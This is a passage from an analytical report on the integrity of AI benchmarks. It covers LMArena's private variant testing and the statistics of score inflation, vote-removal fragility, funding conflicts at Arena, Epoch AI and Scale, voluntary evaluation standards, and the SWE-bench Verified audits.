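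The organisers also dropped models without announcing it. They officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had practically stopped appearing. By then, 80% of proprietary models had been retired, compared with 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. This difference is modest, and old models have to be retired at some point. The lack of notice is harder to defend, because developers cannot contest a removal they have not heard about.

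Removing models can also distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model treats votes from 2023 and 2025 as comparable, but the mix of prompts changed over time. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, dropping one model halfway through a similar shift changed the order of the others. The simulation used invented win probabilities, so it doesn't show how far the real leaderboard was off.

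Cohere, the AI developer whose research arm led the study, competes with the companies the study criticised, as the paper acknowledges, and so has an interest in finding that the ranking favours them. Cohere's staff had noticed that their open-weight model Aya Expanse seldom appeared in battles. They asked the organisers about it in November 2024 and learned in those discussions that some developers were testing several variants privately. However, several co-authors work at universities and non-profits, and most of the battle records are public, so others can repeat much of the analysis. The private-variant counts come from a short scrape that is harder to repeat. The abstract in the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the numbers but no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI.

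### Why the best of several variants scores too high

A model's measured score is its true score plus an error, because only a finite number of people have voted. When a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest score, it tends to pick one whose error was positive, even if the variants are identical.

After n votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 10 points at about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points at 3,000. (Each vote carries p(1 − p) = ¼ of a unit of information about the log-odds, and one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or 174 points.) Ties reduce the error somewhat. If ten variants are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve, the highest of their scores will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average.

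| Equal variants tested | Expected excess at 1,200 votes each | Expected excess at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

The excess grows quickly over the first few variants and then slowly, so only a tight cap on variants reduces it much. Going from 50 variants to 27 barely lowers it.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

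LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, since the gap was 17 points and the intervals were about 21 points either side. But a developer who publishes the better of two results is exploiting that noise, and LMArena gave no reason to think that the four models in between were worse than the copy that scored 1,069.

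The company had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in a summary but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text, and these figures cannot come from the same simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. Its own simulation, which started from real arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14, so 11 is believable. With 1,200 votes per variant, the formula gives about 22, still far short of 100.

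LMArena's other argument was that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. If all votes count equally, the excess shrinks in proportion to the share of votes that were used to select the model. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants with 1,200 votes each and publishes the one with the highest score, which is 15 points too high. The expected excess falls to 8 points after 1,200 new votes and 6 after 2,000, and it takes about 10,800 to bring it down to 1.5. LMArena is therefore right that the bias eventually disappears, but the full excess is still present on launch day, when journalists and customers are most likely to look.

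Arena could remove the bias immediately by discarding the votes from the selection stage and scoring the model only on new ones, though the margin of error would be wider for some weeks. It is technically able to do this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1. The changelog gives no reason for the change.

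Fresh votes do not remove the part of the gain that comes from finding a better model. Variants of a model usually differ in quality, so a developer that tests many will often find one that voters really do prefer. The 38-point gap between the two larger Aya models is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so some of it was probably real. LMArena regards finding the best variant as part of a benchmark's job. That is fair when every developer has the same chance, but if one company tries 27 variants and another tries one, their ranks partly reflect how many attempts each had.

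### The rest of LMArena's reply

LMArena rejected the claim that it gave large companies preferential treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked if the system had capacity, and that larger laboratories submit more because they build more. It also said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine pre-release models since January 2025, including image models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four private variants from Cohere in the first quarter, all for the study. Both counts may be right, since they cover different periods and leaderboards. Neither shows whether a university group in 2024 would have known that it could enter ten variants at once.

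LMArena denied having an unstated policy, since it had published its rules on pre-release tests in March 2024. Those rules let a developer enter an unreleased model anonymously, receive its score privately and withdraw it. They describe testing one model at a time and do not mention that a developer may test many variants in parallel and publish the winner. LMArena promised to state this explicitly, which suggests that the older wording had not made it clear.

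LMArena's and the study's figures for the share of data going to open models differed mostly because they used different definitions. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused the study of claiming 8.8%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% combined. LMArena's complaint is justified if a reader takes the lower figure to cover all open models, but no large factual disagreement remains.

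LMArena also objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge, and so was not evidence about the live leaderboard. That objection is too strong, because Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the arena's human rankings. Still, a correlation across many models does not guarantee that a model trained on arena prompts would gain as much with human voters, and nobody has published a test of this.

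LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This is a sensible choice for a product, but it gives the leading developers more prompts to learn from, which LMArena did not address in its reply. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the team called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences.

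### The rules before and after

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the May 2024 policy, the versions LMArena published in mid-2025 and on September 8, 2025, and Arena's April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | 2024 | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, with no retraction | Private scores go only to the developer | Same | Same |
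| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No limit | Several variants allowed, no limit | Same |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule |
| Show models in the pairings that most reduce uncertainty | No rule in the text | More often for high scores and for uncertain ones | "Typically uniform", with more for new or leading models |
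| List every model removed | No public list | Public list from June 15 | Public list |

Arena adopted the last recommendation, partly adopted the one on sampling, and did not adopt the other three. The September 2025 rule took uncertainty into account, as the researchers had asked, but it also favoured models with high scores. The 2026 rule is more equal as written, but how equal it is in practice depends on the adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and user experience". Arena does not promise in the policy to publish how often each model appears.

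Arena's refusal to publish private scores matters most, because other remedies depend on publishing them. If readers could see that a model was the best of 27 variants, they could discount its score, and a cap on variants would be less necessary. Arena's position has some merit, since a developer may not want rivals to see scores for products it has abandoned, and might stop testing early versions in public if it had to reveal them. But Arena could publish the number of variants without their names or scores, which would do developers very little harm. Arena also sells evaluations to model developers, so it has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive.

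Arena has gone further than the recommendations in one respect, in direct response to the Maverick episode. A developer that wants a model listed before its general release must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model publicly available within two weeks of the score. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it, though Arena alone decides whether they differ. For models that are already public, Arena can no longer stop a test once it has begun and must publish the score, whatever it is. Developers can therefore retract only the scores of unreleased models.

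LMArena changed its plan to flag scores from heavy private testing before carrying it out. In April 2025 it said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The "preliminary" tag it introduced on September 18, 2025 is better because it covers every model that developers tested anonymously before release. But the tag lasts until "enough" fresh votes have come in, and Arena does not say how many that is.

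LMArena has become less open with its data. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 1 so that others could reproduce the ranking. By September it was promising only "a fraction of the data", and the 2026 policy uses the same words. LMArena says in both later versions that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data, but outsiders can use it to check the method, not to recompute the published ranks. The 2024 and mid-2025 policies also limited developers to samples of up to 20% of the votes after a private test. The versions from September 2025 onward do not include this limit.

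The changelog Arena has kept since July 2025 is an improvement because readers can follow what changed and why. It records, for instance, that Arena began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they occur, so that models with few votes count fairly. In May 2026 Arena started to include votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into battles. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to, and it added a correction for each bias. Arena says the reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it samples the models. Reweighting does correct for some models appearing more often than others, but it cannot correct for a developer choosing its luckiest variant.

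By October 2026, a further version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, had restricted the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models that are available worldwide. It had also dropped a sentence that let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) for tests of released models. It still did not cap the number of variants or provide for publishing private scores.

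### Two votes in 57,477

Even without private testing, the top rankings on a voting leaderboard can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, asked how few votes would have to be removed to change the order of the leading models. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and reran the full calculation to check the result.

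In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing three votes changed the top five, and removing two was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both of those votes, one of the previews had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets affect scores the most because a vote's effect is proportional to how unlikely the result was under the scoring formula. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss changes its score nine times as much as a win.

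Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in MIT News's *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that some of the influential votes may have come from users who misclicked or were not paying attention. The study recommends asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that do not help to tell models apart.

| Ranking | Votes or matches removed to change first place | Share |
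|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The result is easy to exaggerate because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking. The two models were versions of the same product with nearly equal scores, so they were effectively tied. Basketball results, which are widely trusted, are also fragile by this measure. MT-bench held up much better, probably because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. Public voting is less stable but covers a wider range of questions.

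The ranking's fragility matters more when someone has a reason to manipulate it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of about 1.7 million, changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Singh and colleagues note that Arena tells developers when a private test begins and under what code name, which could help a dishonest developer vote for its own model. They did not look for evidence that anyone had done so.

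Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, which gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. For example, if three models score 1,500, 1,495 and 1,480 points, with margins of ±8, ±8 and ±5, the intervals of the top two overlap. Each of those two has a spread of 1 to 2, and the third model stays third. The spread shows the top two as tied, while the rank column lists one of them as the winner. The margins only cover chance variation in the votes, so they would be no wider for a model chosen as the best of 27 tested variants.

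## Who pays for benchmarks, and what conflicts of interest follow?

Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, and most other providers also have financial ties to someone with an interest in the results. Good tests are expensive because people must write original tasks and check the answers, and running each new model costs money. A provider has a conflict of interest when its income or its owners' holdings give it a reason to prefer one result over another. The conflict can exist without changing any score, so a financial tie doesn't prove that a ranking is distorted.

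### Sources of money

| Source | Example | Whom the provider has a reason to please |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and donations | Epoch AI | Foundations, which choose what to support |
| Fees from ranked developers | Arena | The developers that spend most |
| Investors | Arena | Shareholders, who may also own part of a ranked developer |
| Subscriptions | Artificial Analysis | Companies that choose and use models |
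| Sales of training data | Surge AI, Scale AI | Developers that buy the data |
| Sales of its own models | OpenAI | Its own customers and shareholders |

Most providers have more than one of these sources of funding. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI*, Epoch AI got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. But it also took money from OpenAI to build its best-known benchmark. Subscriptions create the least worrying incentive, since a company choosing a model wants an accurate ranking. But Artificial Analysis also sells custom benchmarking, so subscribers are not its only customers.

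Data-labelling firms pay people to write and grade examples that developers use to train models. One of these firms, Surge AI, wrote the GDP.pdf test in the Artificial Analysis index. A labelling firm's benchmark can help it sell training data by exposing weaknesses that the data would fix. The firm could also sell one developer examples that closely resemble its own test. This conflict of interest is a reason to ask Surge AI who its customers are and what it sells them, but it does not show that the company has sold such examples.

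A provider may also need permission from the companies it tests. Iterate.ai, which makes AI software for businesses, ran eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks that it keeps secret. Its report on the results, *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), withholds the name of one hosting company because that company's terms prohibit benchmarking. The omission matters because two other hosts of the same model had scored 26 and 62 out of 100 in earlier runs. A reader who wants to buy the model cannot find out which host produced the better result.

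### Arena's investors and revenue

Before it became a company, Arena was an academic project that relied on grants and donations from Google's data-science site Kaggle, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the hosting company Together AI, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*. When the founders announced the company in 2025, Arena said it had not fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted evaluation services.

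| Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Latest annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | $100 million (June 2026) |

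The first valuation comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). LMArena (2026) announced the second round itself. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* relays TechCrunch's report of the third.

Annualised revenue is recent income scaled up to a full year. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur like a subscription. A dissatisfied developer can therefore cut its spending quickly. Arena's October valuation was 31 times the June revenue figure. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow a lot, and AI developers are among the main buyers.

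Arena earns revenue from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models it ranks, but has not named any of them as investors. The description of TechCrunch's March 2026 podcast *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers", which is misleading if it means shareholders. Two of Arena's investors do, however, have stakes in companies it ranks. Khosla Ventures is an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed is a large investor in Anthropic, so both firms gain when a company in their portfolio rises in the rankings. There is no public evidence that either has tried to influence Arena.

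### What developers buy from Arena

LMArena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. It said customers would get detailed evaluations based on user feedback, representative samples of that feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. When it announced its January funding round, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies it works with. It also promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest.

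That promise covers how Arena measures a model, but not what the developer has learned about Arena's voters beforehand. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which help developers refine models late in training. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes charges that rise with the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer uses. A developer that spends more can thus learn more about what Arena's users like before those users decide its rank. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on arena data sharply improved a model's answers to arena-style prompts, which suggests that this knowledge is valuable.

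Money could therefore raise a model's rank even if Arena counts every vote fairly. Users may still benefit, because feedback can make a model better at what people want. But it is a problem for buyers who read the rank as a measure of general quality, and it puts developers that can't afford the service at a disadvantage, although LMArena promised flexible prices for open-weight models and non-profits.

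Several leading developers pay Arena, so it has more reason to avoid rules they would all dislike, such as a cap on private variants, than to favour one of them over another. Nobody has shown that a payment changed a model's position. If Arena published a dated list of paying developers, outsiders could compare those developers' ranks on Arena with their results elsewhere.

A provider with only a few customers depends more on each of them. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that Design Arena, a newer leaderboard for design work, reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from a small number of large contracts with leading AI developers. Losing one of these contracts would hurt Design Arena much more than losing one reader's trust.

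### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and much of their appeal was that they were new and unpublished. At its release in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. The same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

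In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an Epoch AI contractor using the name Meemi, criticized how Epoch AI had handled OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems, so many assumed that no AI company would see their work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions except for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

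Epoch AI's two explanations of its silence do not quite match. Replying to the post, associate director Tamay Besiroglu apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the work and OpenAI's access. The later statement said the contract had not stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if only OpenAI's identity and the terms of its access were confidential. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was providing funding, without naming it. It could have told all of them, so the contract does not fully excuse the omission.

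The holdout set was meant to let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that it already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing it. Under the final terms, OpenAI would receive the 50 questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own the questions, and argued for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is fair, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them, so withholding the solutions only makes cheating more expensive.

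Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by running it repeatedly to see which changes improve the model. OpenAI staff said publicly that they had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Outsiders cannot verify either statement. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

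Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap between this and the December score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. The funding was undisclosed, OpenAI had privileged access, and some contributors did not know whom they were working for, but the case does not establish that any of this raised o3's score.

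Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The same page reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. These errors are the best-documented fault in FrontierMath, and they do not depend on any conflict of interest. But they made OpenAI's access more valuable, because the company could find mistakes its rivals could not see by comparing its models' answers with the official solutions.

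The terms for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, are better. It consists of unsolved problems, with a computer program called a verifier to check each proposed answer. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot with a grant, and Epoch AI is the benchmark's sole owner. In *FrontierMath*, its announcement of the pilot, Epoch AI committed to selling access to the verifiers on equal terms and never exclusively. Buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was still the only buyer in July 2026. This time, however, other developers could also have bought access.

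### Shareholders with a stake in the ranking

Artificial Analysis also has a link to OpenAI. One of its angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies) sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Artificial Analysis denies that the investor influences its work. The September 2026 index changes helped OpenAI's Astra, which makes the link more awkward, but they are not evidence that the investor played any part, and Astra lost its share of first place in the next version. The company could make its denial more credible by publishing a list of its shareholders and stating that none of them sees new index weights before the public does.

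Scale AI has a much closer tie to a developer. It labels data and also publishes leaderboards that compare models from competing companies. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in a deal that valued Scale at about $29 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. After the deal, in September 2025, Scale released SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, and OpenAI and Anthropic models led the first results. The deal did not visibly help Meta there, but one benchmark is weak evidence, and Meta had no leading coding model to promote at the time. Google and OpenAI reportedly moved to cut back their data work with Scale soon after the deal. Developers evidently worry about a competitor's ownership when their own data is at stake, and readers of a leaderboard have a similar reason for caution.

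### The case for developers' money

Without developers' money, a benchmark may be worse or may not be built at all. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. A commenter on the LessWrong post used advertised pay rates to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Paying mathematicians is still the main cost of Open Problems.

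Only developers can give outsiders access to unreleased models, so a benchmark provider that refuses all dealings with them will test those models late. Developers are also the customers most willing to pay for precise measurement, because they use the results to improve their products. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, argued that no enterprise would bet its business on systems evaluated by their own creators. Midha's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had just led Arena's seed round, but it is reasonable to prefer outside evaluation. A ranking from a provider that developers pay is usually more useful than a score that a developer publishes about itself. Arena also funds independent academic research on evaluation.

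In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend instead that government and philanthropic funders pay for sustained testing housed outside the leading AI laboratories. The report lists RAND among the organisations that do such work, so RAND could benefit from the advice. With this funding, testers would not need to keep developers happy, but developers would still control access to unreleased models.

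Cost and access are strong reasons for benchmark providers to accept developers' money, but they do little to justify the terms of the FrontierMath contract. OpenAI could have paid for the problems without owning them or keeping its role confidential. Epoch AI's later terms show that a provider can take a developer's money without giving that developer exclusive rights.

### Safeguards

Disclosure is the simplest safeguard and would have prevented much of the FrontierMath dispute. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected only to the concealment, not to OpenAI's money or its access to the solutions. Contributors need to know about such arrangements before they start, because they cannot take their work back afterwards. Disclosure is less useful to someone reading a ranking, who learns that a conflict of interest exists but not how much, if at all, it affected the scores.

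Recusal, which means keeping a person with a conflict of interest out of the decision, suits a tie like the one at Artificial Analysis. Excluding the investor from decisions about tests, weights and publication dates would be enough. Recusal cannot solve Arena's problem, because the whole company depends on the revenue.

Fees that do not depend on results prevent the crudest abuse, paying for a better score. A fee based on the number of votes formally meets this standard, but a developer that dislikes its rank can buy less the next month, so the provider's future income may still depend on results. Longer contracts paid in advance would reduce this dependence.

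Separating sales from methodology would keep the staff who decide sampling, eligibility and weights from knowing who pays. This is probably the strongest protection against quiet favouritism, but it is difficult in a young company whose founders do both jobs. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, one of the researchers who created Arena's ranking, invited potential customers to contact him directly. For the separation to work at Arena, he would have to give up either the sales role or any say over the leaderboard's rules.

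None of these measures stops a developer from buying feedback that helps it climb the ranking. That requires a rule about access to feedback. Arena could release the same feedback to every developer after a short delay, or keep one group of voters for the public leaderboard and sell feedback only from another. The second option would leave fewer votes for the leaderboard, but Arena could then test whether models tuned on paid feedback also do well with people whose preferences their developers have not studied.

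## What standards exist for designing, disclosing and correcting a benchmark?

Arena and Epoch AI wrote new rules for themselves after critics exposed a problem. Providers that want an outside standard can turn to four documents. All are voluntary, and none is written mainly for organisations that publish rankings.

### Four voluntary standards

NIST's AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark testing of language models, covers choosing benchmarks that fit a stated objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the first public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, but does not appear to have published a final version. The guide is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, so it helps people who run an existing benchmark more than people who write one. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy is not enough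 as an objective and asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate one. Reliability matters to a firm that wants to leave a model unsupervised.

The *Best Practice* guide published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) builds on the NIST draft. The network links government institutes in nine countries and the EU. Under the guide, evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, check LLM judges against human graders, report uncertainty and keep full logs. If they adjust prompts or settings to get the best out of a model, they should use different questions from those used for the final score. The guide suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point.

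The guide also recommends numbering versions so that the first number changes for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Under this scheme, Artificial Analysis should arguably have called its version 4.2 a new major version and released the answer-key corrections separately.

The NAAIMES guide excludes building benchmarks, interpreting results and testing AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. These exclusions cover much of what critics complain about, such as faulty questions introduced when a test is built and buyers misinterpreting ranks. Agent tests, in which a model acts over many steps, make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. The guide also gives no advice on combining several tests into an index or handling a faulty score that is already public. According to *International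 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, the members will next concentrate on agents.

Canada's AI Safety Institute goes further on disclosure in a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. It wants evaluators to state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The last item would cover the kind of funding that Epoch AI initially did not disclose. But this is a blog post by one member of the network, so it has less standing than the network's guide.

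AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (version 1, December 2025), comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. Speakers at the Forum's launch event came from testing organisations such as METR and SecureBio (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions. An evaluator needs adequate access to the model, which means at least being able to ask it any question and ideally being able to see its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power and time, a transparent method, and control over the scope and methods of the evaluation and the presentation of its results. Iterate.ai would probably not meet the last condition, because it left out a hosting company's name to comply with that company's terms.

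These conditions mainly protect an evaluator from the company it is testing, but a leaderboard's readers may need protection from the evaluator. AEF-1 also assesses one evaluation at a time, so it does not obviously cover decisions a provider makes between evaluations, such as when to change an index's weights. Adan and colleagues also argue that the standard assumes the evaluator already has access. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access those tests depended on never achieved more than partial independence. A university group running a leaderboard on free cloud credits would be in a similar position.

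ISO/IEC 17025 is much older and is not specific to AI. It sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories of all kinds. A laboratory must keep identifying risks to its impartiality, including commercial pressure, and must validate any method it develops. Someone who did not do the original work must decide or review the response to a complaint. If the laboratory discovers that its work was faulty, it must notify customers and recall the work where necessary, and an amended report must show what has changed. ISO/IEC 17025 is also the only one of the four with an established system of outside checks, because accreditation bodies inspect laboratories against it.

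ISO/IEC 17025 would be an awkward fit for leaderboards. It is written for laboratories that know their customers, while a leaderboard's readers are mostly anonymous. Accreditation usually covers a list of methods, and Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index in eleven months. An inspector could confirm that a provider runs its tests competently without learning whether the weights in its index suit any particular buyer. NIST has outlined a general standard on AI testing that it plans to pass on to ISO and its sister body IEC, but it does not expect the standard to prescribe specific methods.

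Other proposals address gaps in these four. The *PREP-Eval v1.0* protocol requires evaluators to register their plans in advance and justify any departure from them, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Following it for an index would have helped outsiders judge why Artificial Analysis changed its weights in September 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evidence that model evaluations are valid and reproducible.

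### How providers perform

The broadest evidence on practice comes from *BetterBench* (2024), in which Reuel, Hardy and colleagues at Stanford scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, from design to upkeep. Quality varied widely. Most benchmarks did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

The study of 1,045 leaderboards by Zhao and colleagues, from the same year, identified eight recurring faults: entries that were confusing, outdated, inaccessible, wrongly displayed, mismatched, missing, duplicated or unresponsive. Most of these are maintenance problems, so a leaderboard could avoid all eight and still rank models by a bad test.

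Later research examined the questions themselves more closely and found worse problems. Stanford's 2026 AI Index cited invalid question rates of up to 42% on a widely used test. Sanmi Koyejo told Stanford HAI, in *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, that mistakes in benchmarks have a huge influence on the industry. They can favour weak models over better ones, which may lead developers to put money into the wrong projects. Well-documented benchmarks can still contain such mistakes, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows.

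### Correcting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself a correction of SWE-bench, which a group of academics released in 2023. Each task in SWE-bench came from a problem that programmers had reported and fixed in an open-source project, and the tests that accompanied the real fix decided whether a model had succeeded. Some of these tests were unfair. One task, for instance, required the model to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message that the task never mentioned. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults.

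*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers screened tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three reviewers examined each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. This eliminated 68.3% of the candidates, and OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose the final set from the rest. They published the instructions to reviewers and all of the reviewers' judgements, so anyone could check the work.

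Epoch AI found 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the leaderboard had solved, and estimated that 5–10% of the whole set was faulty. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found a much higher rate, at least 16% of the set. At least six engineers reviewed each audited task. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a detail of the solution that the description left open. In another 18.8%, they checked for something not in the description. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

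The 2024 reviewers worked carefully, but their job was probably harder because they had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject, while the 2026 reviewers could look at solutions it had rejected. A standard that only requires several reviewers and a written rubric would not have caught these faults, so providers also need to re-examine a test once models have attempted it.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description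 for some tasks.

The faulty tests lower scores, while the leaked answers raise them. A model that failed all of the roughly 82 defective tasks could score at most 84%. Yet by September 2026 the top score published by Vals AI was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but it probably also remembered some of the leaked answers.

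OpenAI's audit could not show how many tests were too lenient, because it only looked at tasks that a model often failed. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, paid four maintainers of three of the open-source projects to review solutions written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected many solutions that had passed the tests. The three projects supply only 95 of the 500 tasks, but the finding shows that an audit needs to include solutions that pass as well as those that fail.

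### Who marked the old scores

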